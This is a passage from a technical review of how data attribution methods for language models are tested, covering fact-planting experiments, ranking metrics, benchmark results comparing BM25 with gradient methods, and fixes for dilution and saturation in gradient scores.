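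They then fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% web text, leaving out the questions. Multiple-choice accuracy improved most with the varied documents and least with the fact sheets, although the model had memorised most of the sheets. There were far fewer fact sheets and each was repeated more often, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

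One experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on documents about two-thirds of the events and tested it with questions about all of them. Accuracy on the trained events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. It rose almost as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on the control events, which the training documents did not cover.

A filter that keeps questions answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards would barely distinguish trained events from untrained ones. Among the questions the model first got wrong, 26.4% of those about trained events would pass, as would 25.0% of those about untrained events. Most of the facts counted as learned could therefore be answers the model got right for some other reason, and an attribution test would look for their sources in documents that may not have taught them.

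Some wrong options were easy to rule out. For one question about who discovered a phenomenon, only one option was a person's name, and the others included "tie" and "Western and Eastern". But Kirchenbauer and colleagues found no single feature that explained the improvement on untrained events, and they suspect the model mostly learned general patterns of the invented documents. A question that GPT-4o failed to answer unaided might still be answerable without the document.

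### Accuracy and selectivity

Guessing is a particular problem for CATT's routing rules, where half of the queries about each category have the answer Cedar and half Birch. The measure that Yu and colleagues use to detect it is called selectivity:

S = P(answer changes | deciding property changes) − P(answer changes | irrelevant property changes)

In the luggage rule, only adding or removing the red strap should change the answer. A model that follows the rule perfectly has a selectivity of 1. A model has a selectivity of 0 if it never changes its answer, or if it changes its answer equally often whichever property changes.

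A simple case shows how accuracy can mislead. Suppose that a model follows a share s of the rules perfectly and gives a fixed answer for each of the others. Its selectivity is s. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/2, or ½ + s/2, because it gets half of the remaining questions right by luck. The averages that Yu and colleagues report for 50 rules fit this formula closely:

| Documents per rule (N) | Selectivity | Accuracy from the formula | Measured accuracy |
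|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 56% | 55% |
| 3 | 39% | 70% | 69% |
| 5 | 49% | 74% | 76% |
| 10 | 72% | 86% | 88% |
| 30 | 77% | 89% | 90% |
| 50 | 90% | 95% | 96% |

The attribution tests left out the N = 1 version, where the model had learned almost nothing, so attribution scores would have measured noise. The same concern applies to a lesser degree at N = 3. Selectivity there was 39%, which is what a model would have if it followed only about two in five of the rules, even though accuracy was 69%. The model may instead have partly learned every rule, and the averages can't distinguish the two cases. Either way, some of the low attribution scores at N = 3 may reflect what the model failed to learn.

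Learning also varied between training runs. At N = 10, selectivity had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across three runs that differed only in data order. CATT's other task, Function Bindings, was easier, with 100% accuracy from N = 5 upwards. But with distractors, accuracy at N = 10 averaged 78%, with the same standard deviation of 25 points. Each model therefore needs to be checked separately, even when several are trained on the same documents.

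### Which facts to keep

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, argue that experiments on training data should select the test items on which the model shows the behaviour under study, since a model may not have learned every fact in a benchmark. For planted facts, the experiments above suggest this procedure:

1. Write several questions about each fact in wordings that appear in no training document. Vary their structure as well as their vocabulary, and prefer open answers to multiple choice.
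2. Ask the model these questions before training. Discard a fact if the model already gives the answer, or finds it clearly more probable than similar wrong answers.
3. Ask again after training, using the exact model that the attribution method will examine. Keep the fact only if the model answers correctly across the wordings.
4. Do the same for control facts that were made in the same way but left out of training. If many of these pass too, the questions don't show that the model learned from the documents.

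For routing rules, the third step should also require that the answer change with the deciding property and with no other.

Several wordings are necessary because a model that answers one correctly may fail on another. *User as Engram* (2026) describes writing facts directly into a model's parameters using a single phrasing. When tested on four facts with five new phrasings each, the model answered four phrasings correctly for one fact, three for another, two for another and one for the last. It did best when the new phrasing ended in the same words as the original. Although this method differs from ordinary training, the results show how much the choice of question can affect whether a model appears to have learned a fact.

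One drawback of the filter is that it removes facts the model has half learned. A model that answers one wording in five correctly has still learned something, and some documents made that answer more likely. Influence functions estimate changes in loss, so they can in principle explain a rise in the correct answer's probability from 1% to 20%, even if the model's top answer is still wrong. Whether a fact counts as half learned also depends on the type of question. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, so an open question and a multiple-choice question can give different results for the same model.

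The facts that pass the filter are also not a representative sample of what models know. The sample over-represents facts that appear in many varied documents and facts that the model predicts with confidence, for which saturation makes gradients small. Facts stated in only one document will often drop out, although users may particularly want to trace them. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) notes that specialist documents such as manuals seldom repeat a fact, which makes it hard for a model to learn. As a low-compute substitute for paraphrasing, the paper's method replaces random input tokens during training but leaves the target tokens unchanged. This might help single-document facts pass the filter, but the attribution method would then have to score a document when the model had trained on many corrupted versions of it.

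A less wasteful option is to keep the half-learned facts and group the results by how many wordings of the question the model answers correctly. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes a test that could provide scores for this grouping. Its training data contains 200 to 300 short documents about each invented entity in each language, and an entity's score is the average over five questions that never appear in that data. An experimenter could then see whether an attribution method fails on every fact or only on those the model barely learned.

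## How well attribution ranks the planted documents

Once the experimenter has confirmed that the model learned the planted facts, they can run the ranking test. They sort the training documents by their scores for a reworded query and its answer, then check how high the proponents rank.

Researchers have run this test since 2022, with conflicting results. BM25, which doesn't use the model, beats every gradient method on some benchmarks and loses to most of them on others. Much of the conflict arises from which words a query shares with the training documents that support its answer.

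### From a ranking to a number

Suppose that method A ranks the three documents about Orla Venn's birthplace 1st, 4th and 9th in the training set, and method B ranks them 2nd, 3rd and 4th. The common measures disagree about which method did better:

| Measure | Method A (1st, 4th, 9th) | Method B (2nd, 3rd, 4th) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1 | 1/2 |
| Recall@3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Recall@10 | 1 | 1 |
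| Precision@10 | 3/10 | 3/10 |
| Any proponent in the top three? | Yes | Yes |

The reciprocal rank is one divided by the rank of the first proponent, and its average over all queries is the mean reciprocal rank. Recall@k is the share of proponents that appear among the k highest-ranked documents. Precision@k is the share of those k documents that are proponents.

Method A gets a perfect reciprocal rank even though its top three includes only one of the three proponents. If the document it ranks first is a near-copy of the query, the method may only have matched strings. Method B scores half as much because it ranks a wrong document first, but its list is more useful for finding every source of the fact.

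Averages can hide such differences. A mean reciprocal rank of 0.5 could mean that the highest-ranked proponent is always second, or that it is first for half of the queries and far down the list for the rest. The maximum Recall@k depends on the number of proponents, so for a fact stated in 50 documents, Recall@10 can't exceed 20%. Yu and colleagues avoid this limit by setting k equal to N, the number of documents that state the fact, so that a perfect ranking always scores 1.

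### Why FTRACE's candidate sets flatter the methods

Akyürek and colleagues could not afford to compute gradients for all 1.56 million training examples in FTRACE-TREx for every query. They scored a much smaller candidate set instead, made up of four groups:

- all of the query's proponents
- the 100 examples that BM25 ranks highest
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
- 100 other random examples

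The examples selected with BM25 are included to mislead methods that match words. The examples with the same answer are included because gradient methods tended to return documents with the right answer but the wrong fact. Even this reduced task took about 15 minutes per query.

A candidate set makes the test much easier, because at most 300 wrong examples can rank above a proponent. In FTRACE-Synth, the half of the benchmark with numbered entities, a query has 62 proponents on average. If a method sorted 62 proponents and 300 other examples at random, the first proponent would rank about sixth on average, compared with around 50,000th in a random ordering of the full 3.19 million examples.

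Unlike the other methods, BM25 gains no advantage from the candidate set. The set always includes BM25's own top 100, so its results are the same as in a search of the full training data. A method that loses to BM25 on the candidate set would therefore also lose on the full data, but one that wins might not.

### FTRACE with real and invented names

The test on FTRACE-TREx used real facts that mT5 had learned during fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues compared BM25 with TracIn, with a method that compares the model's activations, and with the sum of the two scores. They ran each of these neural methods both on the fine-tuned model and on the model before fine-tuning. All figures are percentages:

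| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77.6 | 60.9 |
| TracIn, fine-tuned | 48.6 | 56.0 |
| TracIn, before fine-tuning | 62.4 | 57.5 |
| Activations, fine-tuned | 64.3 | 57.9 |
| Activations, before fine-tuning | 60.6 | 54.9 |
| Sum of both, fine-tuned | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| Sum of both, before fine-tuning | 67.7 | 61.6 |

BM25 clearly had the highest mean reciprocal rank, so it was best at putting one proponent at the very top. The combined method matched its Recall@10, so the two were equally good at getting proponents into the top ten. On the full training data, the neural methods would probably have done worse on both measures.

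The neural methods were also tuned extensively, while BM25 ran on its default settings. Scaling all gradients to the same length mattered most, and without it TracIn's mean reciprocal rank on the model before fine-tuning fell by 33 percentage points. Both neural methods worked best when they used only the embedding layer, where the model first turns tokens into vectors. Akyürek and colleagues took this as a sign that the activation method succeeds largely by matching words, though they noted that gradients at this layer also carry information from the rest of the network.

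BM25's formula shows why it is so hard to beat on this kind of test. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every document, the score of document d for query q is

BM25(d, q) = Σₜ log((M + 1)/Mₜ) × (k + 1)f / (k(1 − b + bL/L̄) + f)

The sum runs over the words t in the query. M is the number of training documents, Mₜ is the number that contain the word, and f is how often the word occurs in d. L is the length of d, and L̄ is the average document length. The constants k and b control how much repetition and length matter. For a document of average length that contains the word once, the fraction equals 1, so the word adds only its logarithm term to the score.

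Suppose the training set has 10,000 documents, "Orla", "Venn" and "Tarsk" each appear in three of them, and "birthplace" appears in 500. Each name then has a weight of 8.1 and "birthplace" has a weight of 3.0, while "the", "of" and "is" have almost none. Akyürek and colleagues included the answer in the query, so Documents 1, 2 and 3 match it on all three names and would each score about 24 if they had average length. Document 4, which copies the query's form, would score about 3. BM25 would therefore find all three proponents, however differently they express the fact.

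In FTRACE-Synth, the same entity can appear under different names, and the results were reversed:

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Precision@10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87.7 | 52.0 |
| Activations | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| TracIn | 100 | 99.5 |

BM25 scored nearly as well as the other methods on mean reciprocal rank, but almost half of its top ten examples were wrong. It usually found one proponent that used the same form of the names as the query, but had trouble finding those that used other forms. TracIn ranked a proponent first for every query.

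These results are the best early evidence that gradients can connect different wordings of a fact. But they are upper bounds, because TracIn and the activation method again ranked only a small candidate set. BM25's disadvantage was also partly artificial, because it treated "entity-2686" and "2686-entity" as unrelated words.

### Larger pools and paraphrased queries

Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *FASTTRACK*, used FTRACE-TREx with a larger pool. They put all the proponents for 100 queries into one set of 10,000 examples, and every method searched the whole set for each query. They reported F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, at each method's best cut-off. BM25 scored 0.40, TracIn 0.02 and the activation method 0.01.

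The pool's size is probably not the only reason TracIn did so much worse. Each FTRACE example hides one part of a sentence, and its gradient depends heavily on which part. Chen and colleagues found that TracIn missed examples that stated the fact but hid a different part than the query did. In the earlier test, Akyürek and colleagues gave each sentence the highest score of any of its versions, so only one version needed to score well.

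TracIn also returned examples that shared only the hidden word with the query. For a query about the Comptroller of Maryland, with "Maryland" as the answer, the first result was relevant, but the second was a list of states in which something "is found", with Maryland left blank.

To see how much BM25 depends on wording, Chen and colleagues ran an automatic paraphraser on the queries and repeated the search:

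| BM25 result | Original queries | Paraphrased queries |
|---|---|---|
| Precision@1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Precision@10 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Recall@10 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Recall@25 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

BM25 kept roughly three-quarters of its original performance, though Chen and colleagues stress how large these drops are. Paraphrasing usually leaves names unchanged, so this is about what one would expect if BM25 relied mostly on matching names and less on matching the words around them. Some of the loss may also come from paraphrases that changed a name or garbled the fact. Chen and colleagues did not report how TracIn performed on the paraphrased queries, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gradient-based method would have lost less performance.

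FASTTRACK introduces a method of the same name that uses a language model to read the documents. The method first groups the training examples into clusters of related texts and has GPT-4 give each cluster keywords. For each query, it selects the clusters with matching keywords and asks GPT-4 whether each example in them supports the queried statement. It reached an F1 of 0.72 on FTRACE-TREx.

FASTTRACK did even better on VitaminC, a set of claims and evidence taken from Wikipedia revisions, with an F1 of 0.91 against BM25's 0.55. Many texts in VitaminC contain the right names but contradict the claim. For a claim that a company's network had more than 100 million visitors a month, BM25's first result supported the claim, but its second put the figure at 95 million. GPT-4 can detect such contradictions, unlike BM25. But like BM25, FASTTRACK never examines the model whose output it is meant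 to explain.

### Two early tests of rewording

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) tested attribution across rewordings without planting any facts. Data Shapley divides the credit for a model's performance among its training examples, using a rule from game theory that averages what each example adds to every possible group of the others. The paper's In-Run version avoids retraining by applying this rule to each training step and adding up the results.

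The researchers trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a large collection of text. They had GPT-4 rewrite passages from the training data to varying degrees, then used each rewrite as a query and checked how highly each method ranked the original passage. In-Run Data Shapley and an influence function both ranked the original very high, even for complete rewrites, which shared few words with it. In-Run Data Shapley ranked it higher, and the researchers suggest this is because estimates of leave-one-out effects are noisy.

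This shows that gradient methods can match texts that are worded differently, but it doesn't test whether they can trace a fact. The query was a whole passage on the same topic as the original, whereas a question about Orla Venn has one fact to match. In one of the paper's examples, a Wikipedia passage about a musician's career ranked high for an invented story about a musician. The passage may well have helped the model write such a story, but the two texts share only a topic.

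Grosse and colleagues had found a limit to this flexibility a year earlier. Before testing an invented president of Astrobia, they looked at which real training passages most influenced the completion of "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington". The top passages consistently contained a phrase similar to "first President of the United States" followed by the name. For the larger models, the phrasing varied a good deal, but the name still came after it.

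An influence function may therefore do badly on a ranking test just because it gives low scores to the many proponents that put the answer first, even though the reversal curse suggests those scores may be right. Some of FTRACE-Synth's paraphrases reverse the order, such as "was written in" and "is the writing place of", but the benchmark can't settle the question because a method could fill its top ten without finding any of the reversed examples. Reporting recall separately for each word order would show whether a method misses them.

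### DATE-LM's opposite results

Jiao and colleagues compared the same methods on two benchmarks and found that BM25 led on one and trailed on the other. The first was a version of FTRACE with 285 facts, ten supporting examples for each, and 5,000 unrelated examples. They rewrote the examples as instructions to complete a sentence because their models predict the next token, whereas mT5 fills in blanks. The second benchmark was DATE-LM's own factual task, which uses false answers such as "Canada" in place of "Italy".

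The table shows Recall@50 in percent. "Activations" is RepSim, and "gradients" is the cosine between gradients:

| Benchmark and model | BM25 | Activations | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE, Pythia-1B | 78.0 | 12.0 | 22.6 |
| FTRACE, Llama-3.2-1B | 85.8 | 45.0 | 12.9 |
| FTRACE, Llama-3.1-8B | 86.6 | 37.0 | 25.7 |
| False answers, Pythia-1B | 30.5 | 37.6 | 49.3 |
| False answers, Llama-3.2-1B | 23.6 | 55.2 | 58.4 |
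| False answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 |

On FTRACE, the gradient method ranked only one to three of the ten proponents in its top fifty on average. EK-FAC, a more elaborate influence function, did worse than the cosine on both models that were small enough to run it on. These results also make it less likely that the gradient methods' poor results in 2022 were specific to mT5.

Jiao and colleagues argue that FTRACE favours BM25 because its queries and proponents are similar in wording, and that their own task makes the comparison fair. Their task does remove BM25's main advantage, because a query about Pietro Ferrero's death has a proponent about the origin of a cheese. An example about where someone else died would share more words with the query and might still count as wrong.

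The change also turns a weakness of gradient methods into an advantage. On FTRACE, Akyürek and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that TracIn returned examples that had the same answer as the query but contained no relevant fact. In DATE-LM's task, the proponents of a false answer share that answer but are otherwise about different things, so a method that only looked for training examples ending in "Canada" might do very well.

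Akyürek and colleagues included a baseline that only matches answers, giving the same score to every example that contains the query's answer and zero to the rest. Its mean reciprocal rank on FTRACE-TREx was only 14.5%. DATE-LM reports no such baseline, so it isn't clear how far the gradient methods went beyond matching the answer.

Results on the largest model also weaken the case for gradients. Comparing activations worked as well as comparing gradients, and the plain dot product of gradients, without scaling for length, found only 22.6% of the proponents, fewer than BM25. BM25 was also better than its recall suggests, because it usually put a proponent at or near the top (its mean reciprocal rank on this task was between 0.68 and 0.83), though it missed most of the others.

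### FakeWiki's reworded questions

Li and colleagues tested how well retrieval works when the question changes. They asked nine models about the invented articles in FakeWiki and tried to find the source of each response. They counted a search as successful if any valid version of the article was among the first ten results. By this rule, methods A and B in the Orla Venn example would both get full marks, as would a method that found only Document 1.

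The table shows the percentage of successful searches, averaged over the nine models:

| Form of the question | Best text-search baseline | SteerFuse | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Obfuscated | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| In a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| With added noise | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The baseline scores are generous because Li and colleagues picked the best of eleven search methods separately for each model and each form of question. SteerFuse adds a score based on the model's activations to an ordinary text search. The trained scorer is a small neural network that learned from responses labeled with their sources. It was trained on 80% of the articles, with anti-documents as examples of wrong answers, and tested on the other 20%. It had therefore practiced the same kind of task, using labels that an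 auditor of a real model would rarely have.

Every method scored low on indirect questions, such as riddles, but the cause may be the models' answers rather than the attribution. A model may misunderstand a riddle and answer wrongly or vaguely, in which case no article supports its response. Testing only the responses that contain the right answer would show whether the methods can trace them.

The success of text searches depended heavily on whether their input included the article's subject. For Qwen2.5-7B, one search method that used only the model's response found the source of 7.3% of the answers to the original questions. When the same method also had the question, it found 70.9%. A response such as "Tarsk" contains little to search for, whereas a question usually names its subject. When the questions were obfuscated, the response alone led to the source 59.2% of the time, and adding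 the question reduced this to 18.3%. Li and colleagues suggest that responses to the obfuscated questions sometimes still shared words with the source.

The trained scorer's results also depended on how the questions were worded. On the original questions, it did best with text features alone, which contained nothing from inside the model. On obfuscated questions, features based on the model's activations worked more than three times as well as text features. Activations may hold information about the source that remains when the wording changes, although extracting it required a trained network.

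The scorer's lead over the baseline was greatest for two models with 8 billion parameters, but more because the baselines were weak than because the scorer was strong. On the reworded questions, the scorer averaged 51.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 49.2% for Llama-3.2-1B, while the best baseline averaged 24.2% and 44.4%. This weakens Li and colleagues' suggestion, based on that lead, that larger models make sources easier to recover.

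Text search does worse when only the first result counts. For Qwen3-8B and the original questions, the best baseline ranked a source in its top ten 43.1% of the time but first only 12.5% of the time. Anti-documents, which keep the article's name and most of its wording, may have taken many of the first places, but Li and colleagues do not report how often they did.

FakeWiki can't settle the dispute over BM25, because Li and colleagues tested neither BM25 nor any influence function. The most similar method they tested was MinHash, which also compares words but almost never found a source. MinHash measures how much two whole texts overlap, so a short answer scores low against a 500-word article even if the article contains it. BM25 gives extra weight to rare words and could have done far better.

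### Two readings of BM25's strength

One explanation for BM25's lead is that attribution methods are weak. If a keyword search can find the documents that state a fact, a method with access to the model should find them too. Yu and colleagues favour this explanation for their benchmark, CATT, where BM25 also beats the gradient methods. TracIn's results on the Maryland query support it, since they include a list of states that has no information about a comptroller.

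The other explanation is that the tests favor methods that match names. TREx labels a sentence as stating a fact by marking where the subject and object appear in it, so most proponents contain the words BM25 searches for. The labels therefore come close to defining a correct answer as a document with the right names. When the names change form, as in FTRACE-Synth, or the subjects differ, as in DATE-LM, BM25 no longer leads.

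Both explanations are partly right. Shared names account for most of BM25's high scores, so those scores are weak evidence of where a model learned a fact. But shared names don't explain why gradient methods miss documents that state the fact in plain words. This failure looks worse than it is on FTRACE-TREx, because mT5 learned many of its facts partly from documents that the labels leave out. On CATT, the labelled documents are the only source of each fact, so unlabelled sources can't explain any misses.

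BM25's success also doesn't mean it can replace attribution to save compute. Schoenegger and Roth tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two randomly chosen documents another method would rank higher. They suggest that methods from different families do similarly well on benchmarks because they agree on these pairwise comparisons, even though their full rankings differ. Two methods can therefore have the same recall but rank the documents' influence on the model differently.

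A useful control would run each attribution method on a model that had never trained on the planted documents. If the ranking were just as good, the method would be matching texts rather than detecting what the model had learned. Akyürek and colleagues ran a similar test with TracIn on mT5 before fine-tuning, and it ranked the proponents better than it did after fine-tuning. This result isn't conclusive, because gradients taken before training can correctly predict what a model will learn from a document, and gradients taken afterwards may have shrunk through saturation. But it does show that a high rank alone isn't evidence that the model has already learned from that document.

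A ranking test to decide between the two explanations would require proponents that refer to Orla Venn in different ways, distractors that name Venn without giving a birthplace, and distractors that mention Tarsk with someone else. FTRACE-Synth comes close, because it varies the names and its candidate sets include random examples with the query's answer. But Akyürek and colleagues ranked only those small sets, and the sentences about numbered entities are unlike ordinary text. FakeWiki's anti-documents are a more natural model for distractors that keep the right name.

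## Why the evidence gets lost inside reworded documents

Unlabelled sources and disguised names can't explain why gradient methods miss documents in CATT. To find out why, Yu and colleagues ran more than a dozen attribution methods on models fine-tuned on different versions of the benchmark, then split each document's score into the contributions of its tokens. They concluded that the gradients contain the evidence, but the usual way of computing a document's score obscures it.

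### Recall with more wordings and with distractors

The table shows recall on Function Bindings, the task with made-up functions such as f7, for 50 facts without distractors. Recall means Recall@k with k equal to N, so a random ranking would score 0.02 at every N. Grad-Dot is the plain dot product of the query and document gradients.

| Method | N = 1 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 30 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
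| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

As the number of wordings rises from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's falls less steadily from 0.70 to 0.45. The table shows redundancy hurting mainly the methods that did well with one wording, although Yu and colleagues describe it as consistently harmful. The other methods were poor from the start, and Grad-Dot and TracIn improved a little.

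TRAK ranked the documents better than chance, even though its recall was low. On average, a document that stated the fact had an 80% chance of outranking a randomly chosen document that did not. But in a training set of 2,500 documents, one that outranks 80% of the others still has nearly 500 above it.

Adding distractors such as "The output of g7(31) is v7" reduced TRAK's recall to 0.01 or less at every N, and EK-FAC's to between 0.01 and 0.18. When Yu and colleagues compared each fact's documents only with that fact's own distractors, no gradient method did better than chance, and some clearly ranked the distractors higher. RepSim ranked them higher essentially every time. BM25's recall stayed between 0.89 and 1.00 because the distractors lack the name f7.

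The number of facts mattered less for most methods, but EK-FAC's recall at N = 10 without distractors fell from 0.67 with 50 facts to 0.22 with 100.

On Rule Routings, the task with rules for sorting objects into two queues, no gradient method scored above 0.32 at any N, while BM25 found every document.

### Averaging over every token

A document's loss is the average of its tokens' losses, so its gradient is the average of its tokens' gradients, and its influence score is an average with one term per token. Grosse and colleagues used these terms to show which parts of a passage carried its influence. Yu and colleagues later used them to find out why a document ranked where it did. A token's term does not measure the effect of deleting that token, because the model's activations at each position also carry information from earlier words.

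Suppose a 100-token article about Orla Venn gives the birthplace in two tokens. Those two tokens score 1 each and the other 98 score 0, so the article averages 0.02. A general article about glassblowing doesn't mention where Venn was born, but it ranks higher because all 100 of its tokens vaguely resemble the query and score 0.03 each.

Yu and colleagues call this dilution. It is worst when documents differ in length. If a 250-token CATT document (the true source) and a 12-token distractor each had one token that scored 1 and zeros for the rest, the CATT document would average 0.004 and the distractor 0.08.

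A single uninformative token can substantially affect attribution. In earlier work, Akyürek and colleagues tested whether TracIn should include the token that marks the end of each answer, which is the same for every fact. With mT5 before fine-tuning, including it lowered the mean reciprocal rank on FTRACE-TREx by about 25 percentage points. With the fine-tuned model, including it raised the score by 5.5 points, but the uncertainty was almost as large as the increase.

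An example from another method also suggests that the evidence occupies a small part of a document. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) measures how much each training token's log-probability differs between two updated versions of a model. In this factual example, the most influential tokens included the phrase "centered on the city of Rome". The example is consistent with a few relevant tokens among many others, but it does not test that explanation.

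### How confidence shrinks the gradient

Averaging would obscure the evidence less if the tokens that state the fact had very high scores. Saturation prevents such high scores, because the model may predict those tokens with near certainty by the end of training.

The size of the effect follows from the loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual training loss, known as cross-entropy, is −log p. Yu and colleagues compared it with the negative log-odds, which uses the ratio of p to the probability of all other tokens together:

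L_CE = −log p

L_LO = −log(p / (1 − p)) = −log p + log(1 − p)

Both losses depend on the model's parameters only through p, so the chain rule gives

∇L_CE = −(1/p) ∇p

∇L_LO = −(1/p) ∇p − (1/(1 − p)) ∇p = −(1/(p(1 − p))) ∇p

Multiplying the last line by 1 − p gives the line for cross-entropy:

∇L_CE = (1 − p) ∇L_LO

For a single token, the cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. The cross-entropy gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the token's predicted probability. It is therefore half as long at p = 0.5, a tenth as long at 0.9, and a hundredth as long at 0.99.

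The log-odds gradient does not shrink in this way. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the negative log-odds with respect to the correct token's logit is always −1, and the derivatives for all the other tokens are positive and add up to 1. The length of this gradient therefore stays between 1 and √2, however confident the model is. This bound applies only to the gradient with respect to the logits, because the gradient with respect to the parameters also depends on how strongly the parameters affect the logits.

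Document 2 reads "The glassblower Orla Venn, a native of Tarsk, opened a first workshop at nineteen". A model that has learned Venn's birthplace might give "Tarsk" a probability of 0.99 and "workshop" a probability of 0.2. Cross-entropy then gives "Tarsk" a weight of 0.01 and "workshop", which is irrelevant to the query, a weight of 0.8, or eighty times as much. The document's averaged gradient therefore mostly reflects the words the model still predicts poorly.

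Yu and colleagues saw this shift in the ten tokens that contributed most to each Function Bindings document's score. Under cross-entropy, the answer token, such as v7, appeared among them 0.2 to 1.3 times as often as expected by chance. With log-odds gradients, it appeared 5 to 11 times as often as expected, or 3 to 7 times with distractors in the training set. In one illustration, changing only the loss moved a true source from rank 582 out of 1,000 to first place.

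### A weight that favours the distractors

TRAK already uses log-odds, but it brings the factor 1 − p back in a later step. Park and colleagues chose the log-odds, f, as the model's output because cross-entropy can then be written as log(1 + exp(−f)), which is the loss of a logistic regression. The formula for leaving one example out of a logistic regression includes the factor 1 − p for that example. For a document with many tokens, Yu and colleagues' version of TRAK uses one minus the average probability of the tokens for this factor.

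This weight was about 0.008 for documents that stated a fact, which the model had nearly memorised, but between 0.17 and 0.20 for distractors. The model probably predicted the distractors less well because the function name or number that follows "The output of" can't be worked out from those words. TRAK therefore multiplied a distractor's score by a weight more than 20 times larger than the weight for a document that stated a fact, and a distractor ranked first for every query.

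Removing the weight raised TRAK's recall with distractors from 0.01 to 0.85 at N = 1. Recall reached only 0.23 at N = 5 and stayed at zero at N = 50, so the weight is not the only problem.

### Earlier signs of saturation

Researchers had noticed before CATT that attribution methods underrate training examples that a model has learned well. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, named this the low-loss penalty. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 ordinary examples plus 150 handwritten zeros, which shared a class with pictures of airplanes. Standard methods did not rank these zeros as influential when the classifier recognised other handwritten digits. Scaling every gradient to the same length improved a measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times.

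This bias also gives unusual examples too much credit. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), abnormal or mispredicted examples often appear influential for every test example. *TAKE* (2026), a paper on condensing text datasets, describes a similar "hard-sample bias" that arises when researchers score training examples only at the end of training.

Scaling whole gradients did not solve the problem in CATT. The cosine, which divides out the length of both gradients, had an average recall of 0.08 without distractors, compared with 0.07 for the plain dot product. An image has one label, so scaling its gradient restores the weight of its only prediction. But a document contains hundreds of predictions, and scaling its gradient increases the contributions of "Tarsk" and "workshop" by the same factor, so "Tarsk" still has an eightieth of the weight.

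Akyürek and colleagues had also blamed saturation for TracIn's weak results on FTRACE-TREx, but they meant saturation of the query. If mT5 already predicted the answer confidently before fine-tuning, the query's gradient would stay close to zero during fine-tuning, and TracIn would have almost nothing to measure. In CATT, the model learns the fact during fine-tuning, and the saturation that distorts the ranking is in the documents it learned from.

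The FTRACE-TREx results only partly fit either account. For facts that mT5 learned in fine-tuning, TracIn did better with gradients from before fine-tuning than with gradients from during it, as expected if fine-tuning saturates the documents. But for facts that mT5 had learned in pretraining, gradients from during fine-tuning did better, with a mean reciprocal rank of 64% compared with 54% for the earlier gradients. Akyürek and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups of facts directly, because facts learned in pretraining had about 2.5 times as many proponents. Still, saturation alone does not explain why later gradients worked better for facts learned in pretraining.

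### What each repair contributes

Yu and colleagues replaced the cross-entropy gradient of every document token with its log-odds gradient, and they scored each document by the average of its ten highest-scoring tokens. In the Orla Venn example, two of the true source's top ten tokens score 1 and the other eight score 0, so the document scores 0.2. The glassblowing article still scores 0.03 and now ranks below it.

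The table shows the recall of Grad-Dot on one training run of each task, with 50 facts and 50 documents per fact:

| Scoring | Function Bindings | With distractors | Rule Routings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Cross-entropy, top ten | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Log-odds, top ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |

With distractors, each change alone raised recall to about a third, and the two together made the ranking perfect. Each change alone worked better in this run than in most. Across all values of N with distractors, Grad-Dot averaged 0.14 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.05 with log-odds alone, and 0.99 with both.

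Yu and colleagues applied both changes to six methods that had token scores and normally used cross-entropy. Gains in average recall over the three tasks ranged from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for Grad-Dot. TrackStar's recall with distractors remained low, at 0.13. TrackStar divides each document's score by a measure of its gradient length, which Yu and colleagues suspect favours short documents, though they did not check.

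Without distractors, changing the loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Log-odds gradients averaged over every token already give Grad-Dot a recall of 0.99 over all values of N. The average still includes the irrelevant tokens, but they no longer outweigh the answer.

Distractors make averaging a problem again, mainly because they are much shorter than the true sources. Yu and colleagues also tried adding up the log-odds scores of all tokens instead of averaging them. With distractors, this raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.05 to 0.85 and EK-FAC's from 0.18 to 0.99, without discarding any tokens. So most of the top-ten rule's benefit there comes from no longer dividing the true sources' scores by 250 and the distractors' by 12.

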